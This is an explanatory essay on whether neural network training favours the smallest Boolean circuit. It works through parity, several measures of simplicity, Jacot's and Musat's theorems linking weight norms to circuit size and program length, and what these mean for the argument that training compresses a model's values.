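# Do trained neural networks settle on the smallest circuit? Circuit complexity, stored answers and the coherence of learned values

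## Circuits, weights and the argument in outline

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. One argument in the field is based on how neural networks change during training. Early on, a network tends to pick up piecemeal rules and memorised answers. With further training, a more compact and general method sometimes replaces them. According to this argument, the change happens because training pushes a network toward the smallest circuit that does its task, and training compresses the network's learned values in the same way. A model that started with a jumble of preferences would then end up with a few broad ones, perhaps not the ones its developers would have picked.

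The part about values comes from Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* (2023). The title is his term for the process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as cases of simpler, broader ones. The part about circuits comes from a comment under the essay, which says that training moves toward "something like the minimum circuit complexity of the whole system". The commenter added that such a minimum usually includes some precomputation, meaning stored results that the network could instead have computed when it runs. The commenter also admitted to not having read the literature on neural networks and circuit complexity, which has since grown. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2026) uses theorems to argue that deep networks find something close to the simplest algorithm that fits their data, with simplicity measured by the number of gates.

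### Gates, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a fixed wiring of gates, without loops, that computes an output from input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Because the wiring has no loops, each gate produces its bit only once, and then the computation ends. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a circuit for 20 bits cannot take 21.

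The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly how long the answer takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. The circuit complexity of a function is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for the function however long it runs, is a different quantity.)

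The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to get it is with a lookup table, a component that stores an answer for each input instead of computing it. Twenty bits have 2^20 possible settings, so the table needs 1,048,576 rows.

The other way is to calculate. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so it computes the parity of two bits. Feed the first two bits into an XOR gate, feed the result and the third bit into another, and so on, using 19 XOR gates in total. If only AND, OR and NOT are available, each XOR takes four gates, because "x XOR y" is the same as "(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)". That makes 76 gates, which is the minimum. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) builds on a 2011 proof by Kombarov that every smallest parity circuit is a tree of these two-bit blocks, with one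 fewer block than there are bits. Some theorists don't count NOT gates, which makes the minimum 57.

Parity also shows why size and depth are separate measures. The chain just described is 19 XOR gates deep. Pairing the bits off as in a knockout tournament reduces the depth to five XOR gates, while the size stays at 19.

For a fair comparison with the rule, we can build the table out of gates too. Half of its rows, 524,288 of them, have the answer 1. For each of those rows, 19 AND gates can check whether the input matches, and a cascade of OR gates can then combine the results. Without sharing gates between rows, this circuit needs about 10.5 million gates, compared with 76 for the rule. An extra input bit would roughly double the size of the table's circuit and add four gates to the rule's.

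Few functions of 20 bits have a circuit as small as parity's 76 gates, though. The textbook *Models of Computation* proves that every Boolean function has a circuit of size exponential in its number of inputs, and that most functions need one that large. The second proof works by counting. Jacot puts the number of circuits with T gates at no more than (3T²)^T, since each gate is one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two others. For 30,000 gates that is about 2^940,000 circuits. But there are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit, because each row of the table can hold either answer, so almost every function of 20 bits needs more than 30,000 gates. As Carmosino and colleagues recount, Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, which is not much better than a table. The tasks on which people train networks, however,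 are hardly a random sample of all functions.

### What training changes

A neural network computes with numbers instead of bits. Its basic component is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. One common function replaces any negative total with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

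Two such units are enough for XOR. The first computes max(0, x + y), the second computes max(0, x + y − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. If both bits are 0, the output is 0. If only one is 1, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. If both are 1, the output is 2 − 2 = 0. Nineteen copies of this network, wired together, compute the parity of 20 bits. Conversely, the chip that runs a network does its arithmetic with gates, so for any network some Boolean circuit computes the same outputs, though it is usually enormous. A far smaller circuit may or may not exist. For outputs that are real numbers, Jacot counts the gates needed to come within a chosen error of the right value.

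Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. They start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. The developer defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For each weight w, the training program works out how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

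w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In practice, developers estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The program repeats this step many times.

Gradient descent changes only the weights. Developers usually fix the number of layers, the number of units and the wiring between them before training starts, so training never deletes a gate. It can, however, bring a weight so close to zero that the connection has almost no effect. An argument about small circuits therefore has to rely on a claim about small weights.

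A weight norm is a single number that measures the overall size of a network's weights. The most familiar one is the square root of the sum of their squares. The XOR arrangement above has six weights, five equal to 1 and one equal to −2, so the squares add up to 9 and the norm is 3. Another common norm adds up the absolute values, which here gives 7. Jacot uses a weighted version of that sum, in which a connection counts for more if it has more effect on the output.

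Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w

The number λ sets the strength of the decay. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, a weight that makes no difference to the loss will fall to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps, and to less than 0.01% after 100,000. Shrinking a useful weight raises the loss, so the next gradient step pushes the weight back up, and it settles where the two effects cancel out. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights.

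### Two meanings of "circuit"

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, also use the word "circuit", but they mean a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation. "Network circuit" is a safer name. A LessWrong post, *the generalization phase diagram*, explains the idea with a program that conjugates French verbs, using one subroutine for regular verbs and another for irregular ones. Each subroutine has a complexity (how many lines of code it takes) and an importance (how many cases it covers). A programmer who is short of space keeps the regular subroutine, which covers more cases per line, and deletes the other. Another LessWrong post, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, pictures a network as a bucket that holds many memorising circuits alongside one that generalises.

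A Boolean circuit has an exact number of gates, but a network circuit has no such count, and researchers have to decide where it begins and ends. If a network has learned the XOR rule for parity but still carries a partial table of memorised answers, an interpretability researcher would find two working network circuits, while a complexity theorist would see one Boolean circuit that is much larger than it needs to be. The leftover table is an example of unsystematised structure, meaning separate rules or components that overlap in function and that one smaller, more general component could replace.

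The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the discussion of Ngo's essay uses both. Ngo would like to measure simplicity "in terms of circuits rather than weights" to connect it with high-level concepts, which requires network circuits. The commenter's minimum circuit complexity is a count of gates.

### Four premises

The argument's conclusion about values requires all four of its premises. The first three could hold for arithmetic and grammar even if the fourth were false.

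1. *Training favours small weights, or something like them.* Weight decay does this directly. Other training practices may have a similar effect: Barrett and his co-authors, in a 2022 conference paper, analysed several of them, including penalties on the weight norm and the addition of noise, as ways to control what they call geometric complexity, a measure of how much a network's output varies across its inputs. Ngo, too, takes it as well known that SGD is biased toward simple solutions, and treats weight decay as an addition to that bias. The premise fails if training, as developers actually run it, lets the weights grow freely or presses on them too weakly to affect which solution wins.

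2. *Small weights mean small circuits, and gradient descent reaches them.* There are two claims here. The reasoning behind the first is that one can cut a connection with little influence and barely change the output, so a network with few influential connections needs few gates to imitate it. Jacot proves bounds of this kind. The second claim concerns the path of training, and a proof that gradient descent arrives at a near-smallest circuit is something he sets as a goal for future work. If a network could have small weights and still need a large circuit, or if gradient descent regularly came to rest at a solution far bigger than the smallest, this premise would be false.

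3. *Small circuits are systematic and hold few stored answers.* Parity is the model case, with 76 gates on one side and a million rows on the other. The standard experimental illustration is grokking, a delayed jump from memorised training answers to a rule that works on new inputs, long after the network has fitted its training data. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracked a measure of network complexity through such training runs and found that it rose during memorisation and fell as the network came to generalise. A task with enough irregular verbs in it, so to speak, would defeat the premise, because the smallest circuit for that task would itself contain a list of exceptions.

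4. *Values are represented in the same weights, and training simplifies them in the same way.* By values Ngo means concepts that an agent treats as desirable in themselves, and he sums up his proposal as "grokking values". He does not expect a network to keep its values in a separate compartment. They would be entangled with the concepts that the network uses to predict the world, so that a value is cheap to represent if those concepts are already there. He also raises a difficulty with this: a simpler value, such as maximising total welfare, might require more complicated strategies for acting on it. The premise fails if values take up so little of a network that shrinking them saves next to nothing, or if the extra machinery that simpler values require makes the network as a whole larger.

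## Different meanings of "simple" and where they disagree

Researchers use "simple" for at least six quantities. One is circuit size, two measure programs, and three measure a network's weights. The four premises link small weights to small circuits and small circuits to general rules, as if these were all the same kind of simplicity. The parity rule is simpler than a table of random answers by all six measures, but the measures disagree on other tasks. Anyone who claims that training simplifies a network therefore has to specify which quantity goes down.

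### Programs, with and without a clock

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. The program can take any amount of time to run. The measure also applies to a function from 20 bits to one bit, because we can list the function's outputs as a string of 1,048,576 bits. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, since a short program being tested may never stop. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as how far a compression method can shrink the string.

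A string's complexity also depends on the programming language or, in theory, on the universal machine (a computer that can imitate any other computer). Changing the machine shifts every string's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator program, which theorists often ignore. Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), doubts that ignoring it is always safe. He prefers to ask how many weights a network uses for an algorithm, because weights are a resource that training has to allocate. For circuits, changing the allowed kinds of gate multiplies the size by a limited factor, which was four for parity.

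Some shortest programs are absurdly slow. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) points out that, for certain strings, they take longer than any computable limit. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds a charge for running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it as

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that print x, of |p| + log₂ t(p)

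where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

Schmidhuber's speed prior turns the same idea into a probability for each string. Up to a constant factor, every program p that prints the string adds 2^(−2|p|)/t(p) to the string's probability, where |p| is the program's length and t(p) is its running time. In the older Solomonoff prior, the program adds 2^(−|p|) however slow it is. Filan and colleagues studied an intermediate version, in which the program adds 2^(−|p|)/t(p), and proved that the strings that need more than t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

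Kt penalizes running time only lightly, because it adds just the logarithm. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) also mentions KT, a harsher measure that adds the running time itself. A million extra steps add a million to KT but at most 20 to Kt, so KT is much more like counting gates.

### Measures on the weights

The weight norm depends on the particular setting of the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. In the XOR network above, suppose we double the weights and the constant going into the second unit and halve the weight coming out. The outputs stay the same, but the sum of the squared weights rises from 9 to 12. To use the norm as a measure of a function, we have to take the smallest norm of any setting that computes it.

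The share of weight settings is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimated it for functions of seven bits, of which there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew 100 million random settings for a ten-layer network and recorded the function that each one computed. A function's share fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

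P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants, and K(f) is Kolmogorov complexity as estimated by a Lempel-Ziv method, which compresses a string by finding stretches that repeat. The formula gives an upper limit on a function's share, so a function with low complexity can still have a tiny share.

The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K. In the standard setup, the bias toward simple functions was strong enough to cancel this growth, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. When Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a much wider range in networks with tanh units, the bias weakened. After training, these networks did considerably worse on new inputs when the target function was simple.

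Carlsmith warns against using "simple" to mean only "probable beforehand", which he calls trivial simplicity. If a function counted as simple because a large share of random weight settings produced it, random weights would favour simple functions by definition. The finding that they do is informative because the experiment estimates simplicity by compression, independently of that share. But a Lempel-Ziv method would give the digits of pi about the same score as coin flips, even though a short program can generate pi's digits, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the share follows true Kolmogorov complexity or a cruder measure.

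The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same outputs. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take a setting of the weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, in the simplest case as

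V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It measures how fast the share of acceptable settings falls as the permitted loss falls.

With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Halving ε halves the area, so specifying the weights takes one more bit. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is 1/4. Halving ε then removes only about 16% of the area, so specifying the weights takes only a quarter of a bit more. A low λ means that the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much.

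Lau and colleagues prove that λ, unlike the norm, stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. It still depends on the data, because an input that never occurs doesn't constrain the weights. It also gives only the rate at which the region shrinks, so two regions with the same λ can differ greatly in size. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume itself to compare networks that lie far apart. Exact values of λ are known for only a few families of networks, such as those whose units are all linear. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on λ in three-layer networks with smooth units.

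### Pi, a random table and a loop

The millionth binary digit of pi is a single bit. The shortest program and the smallest circuit both just store it, so producing it is about as simple as a task can be by every measure. The task becomes harder if the input is a 20-bit position and the output is the digit at that position. A lookup table for this version holds the first 1,048,576 binary digits.

A short program can print that whole table. The digits of pi look unstructured, but they are not random in Kolmogorov's sense, as *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) notes. Using Kt instead makes little difference, because a running time of a trillion steps adds only 40 bits.

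Circuit size gives a different result. About 394,000 gates are enough for any function of 20 bits. We can build each of the 256 possible functions of the last three bits once and use the first 17 bits to select among them. That takes 131,071 selections between two wires, at three gates each. Known methods for finding a distant digit of pi take a number of steps at least proportional to the digit's position, so a loop-free circuit that used one of them to reach the millionth digit would be larger than the 394,000-gate circuit. A much smaller circuit may exist, but no known method provides one.

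A random table can be made by tossing a coin for each of its 1,048,576 rows. Fewer than one such table in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself, because there are too few short programs. There are also too few small circuits to compute most random tables, as Jacot's count showed.

The last case is a loop. Take a rule that turns one 64-bit state into another, and suppose that it needs 500 gates and that there is no shortcut for applying it repeatedly. A program has to contain the rule only once, along with the number of repetitions. For 1,024 repetitions, that number takes about 10 bits, and Kt adds about 10 more for the extra time. A Boolean circuit has no loops, so the result of the first application has to go into a fresh set of gates. The circuit needs 1,024 copies of the rule, or 512,000 gates. Doubling the repetitions again adds a bit or two to the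 cost of the program and doubles the circuit. (Some rules do have shortcuts. Adding 3 a total of 1,024 times is the same as adding 3,072 once.)

A feedforward network, in which signals pass through each layer once, has the same limitation. The squared weights in the 19 copies of the XOR network that compute parity add up to 171. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into the same units, could reuse one copy for all the bits and keep the sum near 9.

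In the table below, the last three rows assume a feedforward network, and their entries are inferences from the definitions, not measurements.

| Measure | Digits of pi, by position | Random table | Rule applied 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | No small circuit known; 394,000 gates are enough | Complex: over 30,000 gates, almost always | 1,024 times the gates of the rule |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Simple: a short program | Complex: about a million bits | Simple: the rule plus about 10 bits |
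| Kt | Simple: about 40 bits more | Complex: over a million bits | Simple: the rule plus about 20 bits |
| Smallest weight norm | Probably large | Large | Grows with each copy |
| Share of weight settings | Probably tiny | Tiny | Probably falls with each copy |
| Local learning coefficient | Depends on the solution found; high for a stored table | High | Probably rises with each copy |

Jacot's theorems connect one kind of weight norm to circuit size, but no similar theorem could reconcile circuit size with Kolmogorov complexity for the loop.

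### Simple classes and simple functions

Simplicity is of interest partly because it might explain generalisation, meaning how well a trained network does on new inputs. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that newer accounts, which appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, have no theorem to match the main one in classical learning theory. The classical theorem ties generalisation to the capacity of the model class, the whole set of functions that a learner can produce. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the functions in that class can fit arbitrary data.

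A bound that Mingard and colleagues use shows how the classical theory works. If a class contains |H| functions and one of them fits m random examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new inputs is at most

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

Suppose a learner can produce only circuits with at most 76 gates. By Jacot's count, there are at most (3 · 76²)^76 such circuits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 742. If one of them fits 100,000 examples, we can be 99% confident that it is wrong on no more than 0.75% of inputs. For a learner that can produce any function of 20 bits, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate of more than 700%, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy.

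The guarantee comes from the number of candidates. An equally large class of very complicated functions would have the same guarantee, provided someone fixed the class before seeing the data. Conversely, Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the class of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity, even though it has only one parameter.

The class of functions that neural networks can represent doesn't seem to be small. In 2017, Zhang and co-authors gave training images random labels, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. On newer accounts, training picks a function with a low norm, a smooth one, or one with low Kolmogorov complexity from among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property of a single function to generalisation in the way that capacity does for classes. Norm-based bounds use the norm to define a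 class, and they are usually too loose to be informative for networks that fit their data perfectly. Compression-based bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in a code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the task.

Good performance on new inputs therefore isn't enough to show that a network has found a small circuit. The claim that training leads to small circuits is unaffected, because it could be true whether or not small circuits predict well.

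Sterkenburg and colleagues sketch three ways to close the gap. We could assume that the world is simple, assume that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or settle for a separate assumption in each domain. Some evidence supports the domain-by-domain approach. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied how strongly image models favoured simple functions, meaning functions less sensitive to fine detail. A stronger preference improved results on images from unfamiliar settings, but more complex models better withstood tiny changes designed to fool them.

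### A reply from universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a more general answer in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but first concede that two ways of justifying a preference for simple functions fail. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking remainders after division by 19, also fits and sends 0 to 9. Each formula belongs to a class of 361 similar ones, so class size gives no reason to prefer either. Nor does experience with earlier problems, since generalising from them also requires a bias.

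Their proposal is to replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information that a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command. In the formal version, a universal machine can consult a store of background data, q. An ideal predictor, M^q, combines the predictions of all programs for that machine, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor p on any data x:

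L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + a constant

L is the total log loss, which is higher when a predictor gave a low probability to what came next. I^q(p : x) is the number of bits the rival's code would save in describing x, beyond what q already saves. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the answers. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information.

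Including background data largely answers the complaint that simplicity depends on the language. Without that data, the choice of machine matters a great deal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Leike and Hutter that any policy can be optimal on some universal machine. With the data included, a short command is enough to specify any language the learner can look up.

This still isn't the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing. M^q is a mixture of all programs, whereas training selects a single function. The theorem shows only that no accessible method would do much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well. M^q is also impossible to compute, and the theory doesn't account for running time.

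The link to real networks is tentative as well. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and co-authors that, in wide feedforward networks, functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the space of weights. Small feedforward networks can encode small circuits, so the proof gives some support for a bias toward small circuits. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

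Even if the theory did extend that far, it favours short programs, and a short program can correspond to a very large circuit, as the loop shows. Recurrence and an external memory would remove the difference, and language models come closer to this when they write out intermediate steps and read them back. Within a single pass through the layers, every repetition still needs its own gates.

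## What has been proved about small weights and small circuits

The second premise begins with the claim that small weights mean small circuits. Jacot has proved a version of this claim for networks that run each layer once. Tiberiu Musat later proved a theorem for networks that run the same layers repeatedly, which relates their weights to the length of a program instead of a number of gates. Both results support the premise, but each has a gap that matters to the argument.

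### Gates for a given accuracy

A circuit of 76 gates computes the parity of 20 bits exactly, and extra gates would not improve it. Many of the tasks that people give to networks have real numbers as outputs, though, and a circuit can only get close to those. Jacot writes C(f, ε) for the number of gates in the smallest circuit whose output is within ε of the function f, taking a root-mean-square average over the inputs. He then sorts functions by how fast this number grows as the permitted error shrinks:

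C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ)

The exponent γ is the rate. Halving the error doubles the number of gates when the rate is 1 and multiplies it by 16 when the rate is 4.

Jacot calls rates above 2 the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime. Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples, and their error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples, so the number of samples grows as ε^(−2). For functions with a rate above 2, the computation needed grows faster than that as ε shrinks.

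Language models seem to be far inside this regime. In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors found that the test loss of language models fell as N^(−0.095), where N is the amount of training data. In Jacot's theory, the error of an ideal learner falls as N^(−2/(2+γ)), and he infers a rate γ of about 18, though solving 2/(2+γ) = 0.095 gives about 19. Both numbers are only rough, because the formula is for squared error and Kaplan and co-authors measured log loss. A rate of 19 would mean that halving the error takes about 500,000 times as many gates, and that ten times as much data lowers the squared error by only 20%.

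### Why averages are cheap

For a given rate, Jacot assigns each function a norm, ‖f‖, which is the smallest number that makes C(f, ε) ≤ (‖f‖/ε)^γ true for every ε. A function with a small norm needs few gates at every level of accuracy. His first theorem is that, for any rate above 2,

‖f₁ + … + f_m‖ ≤ c_γ · (‖f₁‖ + … + ‖f_m‖)

The constant c_γ depends on the rate but not on m, the number of functions. In other words, the functions with a norm below some limit form a set that is convex up to a constant. (A set is convex if every average of its members is also a member.)

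Suppose that f is the average of a million functions, each with a rate of 4 and a norm of 1. For an error of 0.1, each takes up to 10,000 gates, so building all of them would take about ten billion. According to the theorem, about 17 million gates are enough for f, and the same would be true for the average of a billion such functions. (The constants in the proof multiply the cost of a single function by about 1,700 at this rate. They are loose, and with fewer than 1,700 functions it is cheaper to build them all.)

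The proof uses sampling. An average over a million functions is close to the average over a random sample of them, but building an accurate circuit for each function in the sample would still be wasteful. Jacot therefore spreads the work over several levels:

1. Take a large random sample of the functions, build a crude and cheap circuit for each, and average the outputs.
2. Take a smaller sample and build circuits that are twice as accurate. Average the differences between these and the crude versions, and add the result as a correction. The differences are small, so a smaller sample is enough.
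3. Repeat, halving the error each time, until the circuits are as accurate as the answer needs to be. A handful of functions is enough at this last level.

When the rate is above 2, the size of each circuit grows faster from level to level than the number of samples falls, so most of the gates go into the last level. The total is then a constant multiple of the size of one accurate circuit. When the rate is below 2, most of the gates go into the crude levels, and the method needs about ε^(−2) gates, which is more than a single accurate circuit would need. The samples are random, but if their error is small on average, at least one choice of samples has a small error, and that choice gives a fixed circuit.

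Nobody knows a way to find the smallest circuit that is much better than brute force. Convexity would help, because moving downhill in a convex problem leads to the lowest point. But a circuit either has a gate or doesn't, so there is no slope to follow. Jacot turns to neural networks because their weights can change gradually.

### From a network to a circuit

His theorems are about residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list. To get a small circuit from such a network, he prunes it, removing connections while keeping the outputs within ε of their original values.

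The idea is easiest to see in a simplified argument that Jacot gives before the full proof. The argument multiplies each weight θᵢ by a random whole number whose average is λᵢ, then divides the result by λᵢ. If λᵢ is small, the random number is usually zero and the connection disappears. In the rare cases where the connection survives, its weight grows enough to keep the average the same.

The expected number of surviving connections is at most the sum of the λᵢ. The squared error is roughly the sum of aᵢ²/λᵢ, where aᵢ is the size of the weight times its effect on the output. To keep the most connections where they matter, we should choose each λᵢ in proportion to aᵢ. The result is

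surviving connections ≤ R_lin² / ε², where R_lin = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

This formula does not depend on the original number of connections. If R_lin is 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network started with a million or a trillion. A modest number of gates can reproduce each connection, so circuit size also grows roughly as R_lin²/ε².

The small XOR network from the first section has an R_lin of about 6.6 if its four inputs are equally likely. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives a limit of 4,400 connections, which is no help for a network with six weights and a constant. The bound is useful only for networks that are much larger than they need to be. R_lin does have one advantage over the sum of squares. Doubling the numbers going into one unit and halving the weight coming out raised the sum of squares from 9 to 12, but it leaves R_lin unchanged,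 because the output's sensitivity to each rescaled weight changes by the inverse factor.

The simplified argument assumes that the output changes linearly with each weight, which is reasonable for tiny changes but not for deleting connections. The full proof uses a stricter measure, R, which scales each connection by the largest signal that can reach it and by how strongly the output could respond. R is always at least half of R_lin.

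Weight decay penalises the plain sum of squared weights, which is neither of these measures. Jacot notes that, for deep fully connected networks, research on the sum of squares has led to a notion of rank (roughly, how many independent quantities the network passes along), not to a number of gates. Ordinary weight decay therefore isn't enough to satisfy the conditions of his theorem. A developer would have to penalise something closer to R, or someone would have to show that normal training keeps R low anyway.

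### From a circuit to a network, and the squared gap

Conversely, Jacot turns any circuit into a residual network. If −1 and 1 stand for the two values of a bit, AND is the minimum of two numbers, OR is the maximum, and NOT is a change of sign. A few units can compute each of these. The minimum of x and y, for example, is x − max(0, x − y). Because the network's inputs are not bits, it first finds the points of a fine grid that surround the input and computes their binary digits. It then runs the circuit on each point's digits and blends the answers.

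The R of this network is roughly proportional to the number of gates, but it also increases with depth. For a circuit whose layers have n₁, n₂, … gates, the formula is (n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2). If we treat each XOR in the parity circuit as one gate, this gives about 83 for the chain and about 37 for the tournament version, though both contain 19 XORs. Jacot suspects that the increase with depth comes from his method of proof and could be removed.

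A circuit with T gates becomes a network with an R of about T, but a network with that R becomes a circuit with about T² gates. Suppose the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 gates. Then the lowest possible R for a network that does the task is at most about 1,000. If we prune the network with the lowest R, the theorem guarantees only a circuit of about 1,000,000 gates, ignoring constants and holding the error fixed.

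For some tasks, that is still a strong guarantee. Parity takes 76 gates, and the square of 76 is 5,776, far less than the 10.5 million gates of the table. But 394,000 gates are enough for any function of 20 bits, so a guarantee of at most 1,000,000 gates adds no information about such a function. By this rough calculation, the bound is informative for 20-bit functions only if the smallest circuit has fewer than about 630 gates. Even then, a network could contain a compact rule and many redundant special cases and still satisfy the theorem.

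Jacot thinks the gap may be much smaller in practice, because the worst case might arise only for functions whose best circuits go through very erratic intermediate steps. He has a better result for functions made by chaining smooth ones together. If each step has d inputs and can be differentiated k times, the best possible rate is d/k and the guaranteed rate is (d + 3)/k. With 30 inputs and three derivatives, the best rate is 10 and the guaranteed rate is 11, whereas squaring the circuit size would double the best rate to 20.

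R also depends on how smooth the function is, while circuit size does not. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold needs very few gates, but a network needs large weights to approximate such a steep rise. Keeping R low therefore favours functions that are gradual as well as computable with few gates, and a smooth function can have a lower R than a steep one that needs fewer gates.

The same theory produces a bound on generalisation. The previous section bounded a learner's error by counting the circuits with at most 76 gates. Jacot does the same for functions with a limited norm, by replacing each function with a circuit that approximates it. A coarser circuit adds more approximation error but belongs to a smaller set of candidates, and the best compromise gives the N^(−2/(2+γ)) formula, which does not depend on the number of weights in the network. But he acknowledges that bounds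 of this type tend to be very loose in practice.

### Looped networks and short programs

A residual network of this kind still needs 1,024 copies of a rule to apply it 1,024 times. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies looped transformers, which can reuse one copy. These are a variant of the architecture behind most language models, in which a single block of layers runs repeatedly. Each pass also adds one position that the network can use as memory, so it can carry out any computation that a program can.

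Every weight in these networks must be a multiple of a small step, δ, and no larger than a fixed maximum. Musat needs this condition of constant precision because a weight with unlimited decimal places could store a whole program in its digits, however small it was.

The theorem is about the smallest weights with which such a network can compute a function f. If f has Kolmogorov complexity K, then

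minimum of Σ (|θᵢ|/δ)^p ~ K / log₂ K

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The exponent p can be any number that is at least 1, and p = 2 gives the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. A weight of the smallest non-zero size, δ, adds 1 to the sum, so if all the non-zero weights have that size, the sum equals the number of non-zero weights.

The logarithm arises because the position of a weight carries information. If one place in a grid of a million holds a non-zero weight, it takes 20 bits to specify which one. The proof uses this in both directions.

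Suppose a network with n non-zero weights computes f. Units with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing, so we can delete them, after which each grid of weights has at most about n rows and n columns. We can then describe the network by listing its non-zero weights, using about log₂ n bits for each weight's position and a few more for its value. Adding a fixed program that can simulate any network from such a list gives a program for f of about n · log₂ n bits. K is the length of the shortest program for f, so it can't be greater than this, and n can't be much smaller than K/log₂ K.

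The shortest program for f can be turned into a network by encoding its K bits as a pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a square grid of weights. A small reader goes through the grid one entry per pass, using one counter for the row and another for the column. A fixed set of weights acts as a universal machine and runs the program on the input. Non-zero weights can be arranged in a large grid in so many ways that about K/log₂ K non-zero weights are enough to encode all K bits. The reader and the machine add comparatively few non-zero weights when K is large.

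For K = 1,000,000 bits, log₂ K is about 19.9, so the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. If the allowed weights are −1, 0 and 1, the sum of squares is also about 50,000. But the formula is exact only in the limit of large K. For a million bits, the recipe in Musat's proof uses a grid of 2,518 by 2,518 with about 375,000 non-zero weights, over seven times as many as the formula gives. A better choice of grid would lower this number, but with the published recipe the count does not come within a factor of two of the formula until K reaches about 13 trillion bits.

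The network in this proof stores a program and interprets it, so it is more like a computer with a file on its disk than like the circuits that interpretability researchers describe in networks. The theorem implies that no other design can do much better when K is large, but not that every network with minimal weights is built this way. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it also doesn't count running time. Reading that grid once takes about 6.3 million passes, before the program starts. Musat leaves networks with limits on time or memory to future work.

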